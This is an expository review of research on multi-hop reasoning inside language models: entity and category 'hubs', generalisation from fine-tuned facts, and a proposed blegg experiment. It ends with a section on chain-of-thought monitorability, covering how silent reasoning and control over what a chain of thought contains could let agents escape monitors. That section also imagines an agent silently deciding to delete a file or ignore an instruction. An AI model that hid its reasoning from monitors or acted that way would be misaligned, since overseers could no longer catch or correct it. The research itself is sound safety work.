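Teaching the questions in order of difficulty, from two-hop to three-hop to four-hop, reduced the number of four-hop questions the networks needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped much less. In the staged version, the early layers learned the first lookup before the network had to learn the later ones.

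Yao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of layers, assuming that what the network attends to doesn't depend on whom the question is about. For *k* hops, in the worst case, the number of layers *L* must satisfy

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

where *p* is the number of bits in each internal number, *d* is how many numbers the network keeps for each token, and *H* is the number of attention heads per layer. The limit does rise with *k*, but extremely slowly. For a small GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, *d* is 768 and *H* is 12, so the theorem requires one extra layer for about every 1.2 million hops. The networks in the experiments needed more layers after only a few hops, so what training can find is a much tighter constraint than what a transformer could do in principle.

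### When a written step helps

All these networks were trained on two-hop questions or given a fix designed for them. Ordinary text often describes things in small, overlapping groups. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. A page about France names Paris but is unlikely to mention the city's climate, which a page about Paris describes. They propose that written reasoning helps because it connects things that rarely appear together through steps between things that do.

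A case with three variables shows how. Suppose that some texts record whether a hillside faces north and whether its soil is damp, while others record whether the soil is damp and whether moss grows there. No text mentions both direction and moss. Half of the hillsides face north. Of these, 90 percent are damp, compared with 20 percent of the others. Moss grows on 80 percent of damp hillsides and 10 percent of dry ones, whichever way they face. The probability of moss on a north-facing hillside is then

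P(moss | north) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

For the other hillsides, the chance of moss is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. A model that has learned nothing about direction and moss together can do no better than predict the overall rate of 0.485 for both groups. If it first writes down a guess about the soil, it needs only links it has seen. For the first group of hillsides, it writes "damp" nine times in ten and gives the chance of moss as 0.8; otherwise it writes "dry" and gives 0.1. Over many attempts, these estimates average 0.73.

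The experiment used ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 direct links between them. The researchers trained a ten-layer network on each world, showing it small groups of closely linked variables but never showing 25 strongly related pairs together. They then asked for the probability of one member of such a pair given the other. The networks were much more accurate when they could write out other variables first, without being told which ones to use. Writing out irrelevant variables did not help.

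The advantage of writing out steps depended on the structure of the data. Written steps made little difference when training showed nearly all the variables at once. For pairs that had appeared together, direct answers were already almost perfect. When the groups consisted of variables with little influence on each other, written steps could not make the answers accurate, because the networks had not learned reliable links to combine.

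Prystawski and colleagues also found that combining local data with written steps reduced the amount of training needed. A network trained on nearly complete samples, with no pairs held out, needed over three times as much training to reach the same accuracy when answering directly.

The direct answers are more interesting for the hub hypothesis. The networks had learned the individual links almost perfectly, but did not silently combine them across the missing pairs. With 100 links among 100 variables, the average variable has only two direct links, so a hub would have helped little, by the link counts for bleggs. The invented things in *Latent Taxonomies* shared up to six properties, and a new property did spread silently there. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to the number of shared properties, but the difference is in the direction the hypothesis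 predicts.

### What the data has to contain

The random worlds help separate the explanations offered for the failure with Russ and Hay. In a world like Wang and colleagues', an entity such as Ben has 20 facts, which should be enough by Bostock's account. He is also the answer to about 20 other facts and the bridge in many training questions, which meets both conditions that Balesni and colleagues suggested. Yet a standard network still cannot use the fact about Ben's doctor as a second hop if that is the one fact it never practised in that role. These networks need to practise each fact about an entity as a second hop, even when the entity has a rich hub.

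That practice also has to include several two-hop questions for each fact. Models learn longer chains much more easily after shorter ones. A looped network needs less of this practice because it can reuse what it learned from single statements. Ordinary text may provide enough practice for well-known facts. Ye and colleagues think it plausible that most facts appear in richly connected contexts rather than in isolation, but they give no counts.

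An entity hub can also form without correlated features. In the same worlds, nothing about Ben's landlord helps predict his neighbour, but the networks still learned a pattern for Ben that they could reach from many cues and use for many answers. This fits the success of larger models when the bridge between two facts is a number.

These experiments hardly address whether correlated features would make such a hub form sooner or with less practice. Few of them vary the number of properties per entity, and those that do draw the properties at random. Johnston and colleagues' networks joined facts when people in the data had 17 relations and memorised when people had 4, as Bostock's idea would suggest, but the change also altered how much each question counted in training. Lin and colleagues' networks did worse with more relations. A direct test would give some bridge entities properties that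 predict one another and give others unrelated properties. It would also vary the number of properties per bridge entity while holding constant the number of times each fact serves as a second hop.

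## What happens when new facts are added to a trained model

By the end of pretraining, a large model has usable representations of Python, Tokyo and many thousands of other things. Developers usually teach it something new by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little longer on a small set of new texts. How easily the model can use a new fact may depend on whether it already has a representation of what the fact is about.

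To learn that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model only has to attach the fact to its existing hub for Python. It has to build a new hub to learn that Hay is Russ's spouse and was born in Showing, because it doesn't have one for her yet. A model could be good at attaching facts to existing hubs but bad at building new ones, which would explain some of the conflicting evidence about fine-tuned facts.

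### One invented fact or two

Balesni and colleagues tested both tasks, though not under these names. They invented 693 chains like the one from Russ through Hay to Showing. For 450 of them, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without the intermediate step, so that the models could practise combining facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions were used as the test. With 30 wordings of each item, the training data contained 68,580 examples.

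The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four models could answer new two-hop questions if they wrote out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they didn't. Accuracy can hide partial learning, so the researchers also checked how much probability Llama and Qwen gave the right city. It was about as much as they gave a city from a question about someone else. The paper's 2024 version called this failure the "two-hop curse", but the 2025 revision dropped that name from its title.

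Two attempts to repair the failure in Llama 3 did not work. In one, the researchers trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, so that the lookups would happen in the right order. In the other, they added a training signal that pushed the model's internal state towards Hay at the point where the question had described her. This signal worked for the chains with practice questions but not for the test chains.

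The results were different when the model already knew one of the facts. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. They made 17 small sets of such facts, each with about 20 invented people, and included no two-hop questions in the training. The model recalled more than 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the old ones. It correctly answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions without writing the intermediate step. If nearly all of these correct answers came from questions where it knew the second fact, it combined the two facts in about 31 percent of the cases where it knew both (0.20/0.65).

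Llama 3 could also join two invented facts that appeared in the same training document, even when a sentence about the couple's heights and love of climbing separated them. Accuracy fell when the document also covered three other couples, and reached chance with ten, though the right city still received more probability than a random one. This is weak evidence of two lookups, because a model that had simply linked Russ with every city in his document would also beat chance. Llama 3 could also join the facts when both were in the prompt.

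Balesni and colleagues say they cannot explain why one natural fact makes such a difference. Fine-tuning might store facts in a different form than pretraining does, but then combining new and old facts should fail too. They also found that neither the number of wordings nor the training settings explained the difference.

One possible answer is practice. Johnston and colleagues found that small networks needed it before they could use a fact for the second hop. Scala's creator was probably used as a second hop during pretraining, but Hay's birthplace has never been used that way. The fine-tuning data also offered little practice of any kind, with 450 two-hop questions for 900 practised facts, or 0.5 per fact. Wang and colleagues' network had 7.2 per fact and still needed very long training. But practice may not be enough, since Zhao et al. (2025) found in *From Style to Facts* that models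 struggled to use fine-tuned knowledge in multi-step reasoning even after training on similar examples.

The hub hypothesis explains the same results by the number of spokes, since Scala has many and Hay has two. Separating the explanations requires a test with a familiar bridge and a second fact that the model cannot have practised.

### A new fact about a familiar place

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, ran this test on OLMo 7B, a model with 32 layers. They taught it invented facts, such as that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The model had learned in pretraining that the temple is in Tokyo, but it could not have been trained to use John Doe's job as a second hop, because that fact was invented. In a separate set of tests,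 the invented fact was the first hop. For example, they taught the model that John Doe lives in Tokyo, then asked what language people in his city speak.

They ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 for the top place. They also repeated the training with some layers frozen, meaning that those layers' weights could not change. The table gives the average rank of the right answer to the two-hop questions:

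| Frozen layers | Invented first hop | Invented second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

When no layers were frozen, the right answer rose close to the top in both cases. The model could therefore use a new fact about Tokyo as a second hop without any training on it in that role, unlike the small networks trained from random weights.

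The results with frozen layers suggest a reason. In every row but the last, the model learned the single facts perfectly, so it could store them in either the early and middle layers or the late layers. But a fact helped as a first hop only when it was stored in the early and middle layers, and as a second hop only when it was stored in the late layers. Normal fine-tuning apparently stores a new fact in both places, whereas the small networks stored an unpractised fact only in their lower layers.

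If Llama 3 also stores new facts in both places, then Hay's birthplace was probably available in its late layers, and lack of practice becomes a weaker explanation for the failure. Unlike Hay, Tokyo has an established representation that the late layers can use. This is some of the best evidence that models can attach new facts to an existing representation more easily than they can build a new one.

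This evidence is still indirect. An average rank of 1.80 still allows for many wrong answers, so it can't be compared with Balesni and colleagues' 20 percent. The effect appeared only at certain learning rates (a learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights), and Feng and colleagues concentrated on those where it was most reliable. All the bridges were cities. Sensoji's pattern may also be so similar to Tokyo's that a new fact about one spreads to the other without the model first identifying the city.

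The table also suggests a possible reason why one of the failed repairs didn't work. Balesni and colleagues had put their second facts into roughly layers 12 to 24 of Llama 3, which has 32 layers, as OLMo does. In OLMo, second hops depended on the last eight layers. The repair may therefore have placed Hay's birthplace too early for the network to use, although the two models may be organised differently.

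### Learning conclusions after their premises

Feng and colleagues propose that a late layer learns to turn Tokyo into "Japanese" when the model is trained on a conclusion whose premises it has already learned. Suppose the weights already link John Doe to Tokyo, and the next document says that people in his city speak Japanese. The model can memorise this as a separate fact, or it can reduce its error by strengthening a link from Tokyo to Japanese. If the conclusion comes first, the model has no stored premise to build on and can only memorise the conclusion.

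They tested this with an invented rule that gave each city an animal. In the training text, John Doe "dax" Tokyo and "wug" the tiger, but no sentence linked Tokyo to tigers directly. After this training, the model learned which cities some new people dax and was tested on which animals they wug. It did well if the earlier training had put the city sentences first or mixed them with the animal sentences. It did much worse if all the animal sentences had come first, even though it had learned the same sentences equally well. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models gave similar results.

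In a second test, the researchers looked for the learned route in the weights. They recorded how the weights changed while a model learned the animal sentences after the city facts, then added this change to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The copy should give the animal of each person's new city if the change contained a route from cities to animals, but the person's original animal if it contained only memorised pairs. Adding the change improved the average rank of the new city's animal from 9.13 to 1.13. When the researchers instead added the change from a model trained on the animal sentences alone, the average rank was 8.38. The model had also memorised some pairs, since the average rank of the original animals improved too, to 3.30.

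The model's hub for Tokyo gained a link to the tiger that no sentence stated, because the people linked to Tokyo were also linked to the tiger. The model could then connect new people to the tiger through Tokyo. This depended on the model already having a hub for Tokyo, so it shows that a model can extend an existing hub by inference but leaves open whether it could build one for an invented city.

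### Finding the right hub without a name

In the experiments so far, the training data included the bridge's name. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots* that a model can also work out which of its concepts a new name belongs to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five unidentified places with names like "City 50337", which was Paris. One training example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres.

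One distance puts the mystery city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another known city, usually leaves two possible points, and a third shows which is correct. No single example identifies Paris, so the model has to combine several. To rule out easier methods, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances.

When asked directly what City 50337 was, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56 percent of the time, averaged over the five places. When asked what people eat there, they gave the right food an average probability of 57 percent, with the wrong options taken from neighbouring countries. This requires getting from the label to a place and from the place to its food without writing anything in between. Putting up to 200 of the distances in the prompt did not work, so the models probably identified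 the cities during training rather than while processing the question.

Each place had about 5,000 training examples, nearly all of them about distances. The model only had to find the existing hub that fitted those distances. If it had needed to build a hub for City 50337 from scratch, the examples would have been poor training data, because distances contain no information about food. Thirty wordings of Hay's birthplace cannot help in the same way, because the model has no existing hub for Hay.

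The boundary between attaching and building is less clear in another of their tasks, where they gave random names to simple mathematical functions and trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs. The model could often write the definition of a function it had seen only through examples. For some functions, it could also work out the input from the output, although it had been trained only in the other direction. This worked even for adding 883, which few texts treat as a concept. The model presumably assembled the function from addition and a number, which it already knew well. A new concept may therefore be easy to build if it is a short combination of old ones.

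A new name isn't strictly necessary either. In another task, the examples came from two unnamed functions, and the model later had to identify them. It did poorly, but better than when it guessed without the right training.

Fine-tuning can also attach a way of answering to a broad category. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The model's cultural tastes and its views on criminal justice and the environment shifted to match. Two hundred dry questions were enough, and they found similar effects with other training sets, including one about music. Political opinions and tastes go together in ordinary text, so a model that has learned this correlation can infer the rest from the economics. This is inductive projection from a few features to a whole cluster, but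 without swapping the model's internal patterns, we can't tell whether it comes from a category hub or many direct links.

### Why some known categories accept new properties

New facts fail to attach to some facts that a model already knows well. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, started with categories that models already had, such as the continents, and gave each one a random label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model on sentences about an imaginary novel in which Paris has a crab as its emblem and Tokyo has a zebra. The sentences didn't mention continents. A model that uses its knowledge of geography should predict that Munich's emblem is also a crab.

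They did this with 70 relations in 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model memorised its training examples, but how well the labels spread to new members varied greatly between relations. The best predictor was how easily the original category could be read from the member's internal pattern before fine-tuning. To measure this, the researchers compressed each pattern to 16 numbers and trained a probe to identify the category from weighted sums of them. Across relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with the accuracy of the new labels at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model.

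The model's ability to state the original fact mattered less. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for that ability, the number of categories, the number of examples, and how often the things appeared in pretraining text. Mehri and Schütze call a fact "active" if a model can build on it and "inert" if the model can only recite it.

When the fine-tuned model mistakenly associated Munich with a zebra, it was in effect placing Munich in Asia. The categories implied by such mistakes were also more often among the probe's top choices than among the original model's top answers.

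This helps explain how a concept can be hard for a model to use even when the model has learned many facts about it. But the evidence is correlational, because nobody made a category easier or harder to read and then measured the effect. The label could also have spread from Paris to Munich because their patterns are similar, and the invented taxonomy in *Latent Taxonomies* has the same ambiguity.

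### Reversals inside a larger structure

Models fine-tuned on sentences that give an entity's name before its description often can't produce the name from the description, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. For example, a model trained in this order that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* usually can't name the film's director.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of giving such facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With all the facts in the prompt, the model reversed them almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, which is much worse than guessing among the four names it had to choose from. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared as answers in training, regardless of the question. Part of the problem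 was that Daphne Barrington had never appeared as an answer, which fits the suggestion that a bridge has to occur in both roles.

The researchers then used a richer set of facts. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". They fine-tuned the model on 2,200 short articles containing these facts. It now reversed relations between categories more often than chance, but it still did better when the articles were in the prompt.

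Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the other facts provide a second route. Someone who has read that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, has two reasons to think that eagles are birds. This is roughly what the hub hypothesis predicts, because correlated properties give the model several ways to reach the category. However, the celebrities and the invented animals differed in much more than the number of connected facts, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The model could also have learned direct associations between wings and birds during fine-tuning, without forming a hub for either.

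The hardest questions were about categories for which training gave only one fact, the name of the parent category. A model might know only that gruds are abmes, and have to infer everything gruds inherit. Fine-tuning did badly on these questions, as we would expect if a single fact isn't enough to form a hub. But putting the facts in the prompt barely helped, so the questions must also have been hard for some other reason.

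The most effective remedy was to have a model write out consequences of the training facts, including reversals, and then fine-tune on those as well. This often worked better than putting the original facts in the prompt. It gives each new thing both more connections and more practice in both directions, so its success doesn't show which of the two the model had lacked.

### The blegg experiment

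In the comment that introduced the hub hypothesis, Bostock proposed a direct test of whether training builds a hub. Researchers would invent a category and train a model on sentences that use it to infer one feature from another: a round object is a blegg and therefore blue, and a smooth object is a blegg and therefore round, or therefore bouncy. To check whether training had joined these features into one representation, they would then ask the model whether a round object is bouncy, a pair that no training sentence contained.

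Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The most similar work is Bostock's later matching game and *Latent Taxonomies*, while Mehri and Schütze used categories that the models already had.

As proposed, the test would also be too easy to pass. Balls are round and bouncy, so a model could answer correctly without learning anything about bleggs, or could attach "blegg" to its existing concept of a ball. If bleggs were the only category, it could learn to call everything bouncy. And if it can reverse one of the training sentences, it might infer smooth from round and bouncy from smooth without using the category.

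A stronger version would use many invented categories, each with a random combination of ordinary features that is reassigned in every run. Some features would serve only as cues and others only as answers. For example, the training data might include the statements that a striped object is a blegg and therefore glows, and that a furry object is a blegg and therefore contains vanadium. The test question would be whether a striped object contains vanadium. The model could not get from stripes to vanadium by chaining training inferences through another feature unless it ran one of them backwards. The same design works for individuals, with "Russ's spouse" as a cue for Hay and her birthplace as an answer.

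Suppose that training includes half of the possible pairs of cue and answer, and 1,280 sentences about each category:

| Cues and answers per category | Pairs in training | Links a hub needs | Sentences per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 640 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 8 | 160 |
| 8 and 8 | 32 | 16 | 40 |
| 16 and 16 | 128 | 32 | 10 |

A hub reduces the number of links only in the last two rows. If hubs form for that reason, accuracy on the untrained pairs should rise from the second row to the fourth, even though the model sees each trained pair less often. If repetition alone explained the accuracy, it would be highest in the top row. Individual features also appear less often in the larger categories, so the researchers would need a second series in which each feature appears the same number of times regardless of category size.

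In the table, the model also gets more practice at reaching each answer as categories grow, from one cue per answer in the top row to eight in the bottom row. The experiments on small networks suggest that this alone could improve accuracy. Another series should therefore state the spokes separately ("striped things are bleggs", "bleggs glow") and train the model to reach each answer from only one cue, however many spokes the category has. If accuracy still rises with the number of spokes, practice can't be the whole explanation.

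Researchers could test whether direction matters by asking the questions backwards, from glowing to striped. They would compare categories whose features had fixed roles in training with categories whose features had served both as cues and as answers. The work on reversals suggests that a model may not be able to infer the category from features trained only as answers.

Studying the strength of the correlations requires text that describes individual objects instead of stating rules. In the earlier blegg calculation, with features at 90 and 10 percent, a hub gave a probability of 0.82 from one cue and 0.89 from two, while independent direct links gave 0.95 from two. With features at 70 and 30 percent, a hub gives only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 from one cue. A model with no route between the two features should stay near 0.5. Researchers could therefore use the model's probabilities to learn about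 the structure it has learned, as well as to check whether it gets the answer right.

Two controls would show what the category contributes. The first would keep every pair of features and its frequency but replace "blegg" with a different meaningless word in each sentence. If the model still inferred the untrained pairs, it would have found the category from the features alone. It couldn't do this in the smallest categories, where only the name links the two cues. The second control would keep the number of times each feature appears but shuffle the partners across categories. That would leave no group to discover, so any remaining success on the original pairs would have to come from earlier knowledge or a flaw in the test.

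Researchers would still need the swap test to show that the model uses a hub. In questions about a striped object, replacing the blegg pattern with a rube pattern should change the answers about glowing, vanadium and every other property. Replacing it with a blegg pattern from a furry object should not change them. The researchers should choose the layer for these swaps using the trained pairs, then use the same layer for the untrained pairs. Trying every layer on every question would make success too easy, as it did with back-patching.

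The most informative result would be whether the number of spokes affects performance on the swap test. If categories with 16 cues pass and those with two fail, with practice held equal, Bostock's guess about what builds a hub is probably right. If both pass once the model has had enough practice, a hub can form around very few facts, and the problem with Hay was that the model had too little practice using it as a bridge.

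## How much reasoning stays visible to monitors

Companies increasingly use language models as agents that write code, browse the web and operate other software for hours at a time. People can't check everything an agent does, so a second model often reads the agent's actions and chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. This monitor can catch a bad plan before the agent acts on it, but only if the agent writes the plan down. As models get better at silent inference, they need to write down less of their reasoning.

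### Why developers read chains of thought

Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described reading chains of thought as a promising but possibly fragile way to oversee AI systems. The roughly forty authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell from the chain of thought what a model is doing. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they also wanted developers to publish measurements of monitorability and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

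Tomek Korbak had also worked on the experiments with Russ and Hay. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), he said that chain-of-thought monitoring works because transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and because models struggle to keep information out of the chain even when instructed to.

A single forward pass has limited depth. If a calculation takes too many steps for one pass, the model has to work through it in text, where a monitor can read it.

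Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, adds in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that monitoring the chain of thought also depends on how the model was trained. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. If they reward only the results and never judge the chain, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the chains of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect the chains from such judgement. He also accepts that monitoring the chain can miss whatever the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

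OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought make models easier to monitor, and that monitors do far worse when they see only actions and final outputs.

### The argument from hubs

The hub hypothesis leads to a prediction about which reasoning will disappear from the chain first:

1. A model reliably writes out a step only if it can't do the task without writing it.
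2. A model with a hub for the middle term of an inference doesn't need to write that term.
3. Hubs form where the training data contains many correlated facts.
4. Models will therefore stop writing out their reasoning about familiar concepts first.

For example, an agent might go straight from "the company that makes the iPhone" to California without mentioning Apple, but write out every step when it traces the owner of a little-known supplier. If this were true in general, a monitor would probably see most of the reasoning about unfamiliar people and things. The prediction is plausible, but each of its premises needs some qualification.

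### Models write more than they have to

Reasoning models write out many steps that they could do silently. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* had to tell the model not to plan or check anything and to give its final answer as the first token, in order to find out what it can do without writing. A test like this measures how much reasoning a model could leave out, and the model may leave out much less in normal use.

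But this habit may not last. Every token takes time and money to generate, so developers have a reason to train models to write less. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, for reaching correct answers in fewer tokens. Another model scored GPT-OSS's chains of thought from 0 to 4 for how complete and understandable they were. After 200 training steps, the average score on a set of hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. If the hub hypothesis is right, the model should first drop the reasoning steps it can do silently, because omitting them doesn't make its answers worse. Researchers could test this by checking which reasoning steps disappear first.

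Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models struggled to control their chains even when told that someone was monitoring them. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes more recent figures from Astra's system card, the safety report released with the model in September. In chains of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about what its chain should be like 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests gave the models explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often a model would leave something out unprompted.

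A written step doesn't prove that the model used it. Anwar and colleagues cite several studies in which chains of thought omitted something that had influenced the answer, or gave a justification for a decision the model had already made. A model with a good hub for Lennon could reach Yoko Ono silently and then write "the performer is John Lennon" as an explanation. This would be harmless in the "Imagine" example because the explanation matches the silent route, but a monitor couldn't count on such a match.

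### Hubs do not remove the limit on depth

A model with a hub for a concept may still need to write the concept down. The small models that answered "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country had found the bridge but didn't continue to Copenhagen. Even a model that always continues can make only a limited number of lookups in one pass.

Suppose that a task is a chain of *n* lookups and that a model can make *m* of them before it has to write something. It then has to write at least ⌈*n*/*m*⌉ − 1 intermediate results, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a chain of 60 lookups, this is 59 results if the model can make one lookup at a time, 11 if it can make five, and 5 if it can make ten. The chain of thought gets thinner as models improve, but it doesn't disappear unless a single pass can handle the whole task. (Real tasks are not chains of equal steps, and filler tokens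 can give a model more room to compute, so this is only a rough picture.)

The limit therefore protects best against complicated plans. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and concludes that the risk of a model evading its monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But some harmful acts need little reasoning. An agent may need only one or two silent steps to decide to delete a file it was supposed to keep, or to ignore an instruction because it gets in the way.

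### New material can also go silent

Correlations between facts explain category hubs better than entity hubs, since models can also use numbers and individuals with random properties as bridges. In small networks, practice at using each fact as a second hop mattered most. A better version of the argument would expect models to reason silently first with facts that the training data often combines. Those facts will usually be about familiar things, so this revision changes the explanation more than the prediction.

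Its more practical weakness is that a model doesn't always need a hub in its weights. Claude Opus 4.5 could silently make several lookups in a row when the prompt contained the facts as tables. An agent's prompt usually contains much of the information it needs, such as files, emails and the results of earlier commands. If one email names a customer's new supplier and another gives the supplier's address, the agent may be able to connect the two without writing anything, even if neither company existed when the model was trained. A monitor therefore can't assume that unfamiliar names will force an agent to reason in text.

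Astra's progress does not follow familiarity closely. These are some of the scores without written reasoning from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles, each with a new rule) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64% | 89% |
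| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra can follow chains of up to ten lookups perfectly. The facts were presumably in the prompt, because Subramani put its limit at four or five hops when it had to recall them. Its largest gains in the table were on grid puzzles, which require working out an unfamiliar rule. It improved by only 10 points on crosswords, which depend on well-known words and facts. If richer hubs were the main reason for its progress, we might expect larger gains on crosswords than on grid puzzles. The comparison is only suggestive, since crosswords also require spelling, which is hard for models that process word fragments as single tokens, and some of the public puzzles may have been in Astra's training data.

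### Why better prediction means more silent reasoning

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* tokens that actually occur probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always guesses evenly among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, its perplexity on those tokens is about 3.2. Raising the last probability to 0.8 would lower the perplexity to about 1.9.

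Better silent inference can lower perplexity, though perplexity can also fall for other reasons. For example, if a sentence begins "The singer of 'Imagine' and his wife," and continues with "Yoko", a model that can connect the song to Lennon and Lennon to Ono will give "Yoko" a much higher probability than one that can't. During ordinary pretraining, the model can't write notes before it predicts the next token, so it has to make this inference inside the network.

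In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one. Lower perplexity in the base model (the model at the end of pretraining) and some changes to the architecture improved reasoning without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control over the chain. They call the two measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as developers scale them up.

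draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity do better without a chain, and urges all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models. If the relationship holds, it will be hard to avoid, because predicting text better is what pretraining is for. A company could leave out a risky change to the architecture, but it can't easily stop trying to lower perplexity.

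Neither finding shows whether better hubs are responsible. A network can also lower its perplexity by learning grammar, memorising phrases or strengthening direct links between features. Where a hub and a direct link give the same probability, as they did for a single cue in the blegg example, they give the same perplexity. Models with lower perplexity are often larger and may have more layers, which could help them make more lookups even if their hubs are no better.

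### How long a task models can do silently

A no-CoT time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete without writing any reasoning. Researchers estimate how long people need for each task, then measure how often the model completes it this way. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

The estimate for Astra used 31 tests with short answers. Its horizon is hard to estimate because Astra solved nearly everything in some tests, and few tasks were long enough to show where it would start to fail. With only the real tests, the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes. With three imaginary tests instead of ten, the typical estimate would have been nearly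 twice as long. They settled on a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes, and considered anything from 8 minutes to an hour possible.

The fitted curve also shows how uneven silent ability is. If *t* is the length of a task in minutes, its equation is approximately

*p*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/18.7)^0.554)

Because the exponent is small, the success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer. Astra would complete 50 percent of 19-minute tasks and about 26 percent of two-hour tasks, but it would reach 80 percent only on tasks of about a minute and a half. A monitor therefore can't assume that all reasoning will be visible on tasks longer than 19 minutes, or silent on shorter ones.

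For GPT-5.5, the same team had estimated a horizon of 3 minutes, with a margin of error from less than 1 minute to 62 minutes. The two ranges overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain. It is much clearer that there was an increase, because Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 tests. The team had earlier predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

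The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured a similar jump in mathematics, as the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any steps, Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. The system card OpenAI published when it released Astra gave an earlier estimate from the institute of about 30 minutes. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the institute warned that this figure might be too high because the training data may have included the test problems, which is known as contamination. A model that remembers answers would seem better at silent reasoning than it is.

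Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole jump, since Astra also did much better than its predecessor on Subramani's new questions. But there were only 24 new questions, and the 31 short-answer tests are public, so those tests could have the same contamination problem as the mathematics. It seems safer to conclude that Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and not to rely on any particular number of minutes.

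In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) warned that AI oversight would probably weaken without effective intervention. In December, the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网.

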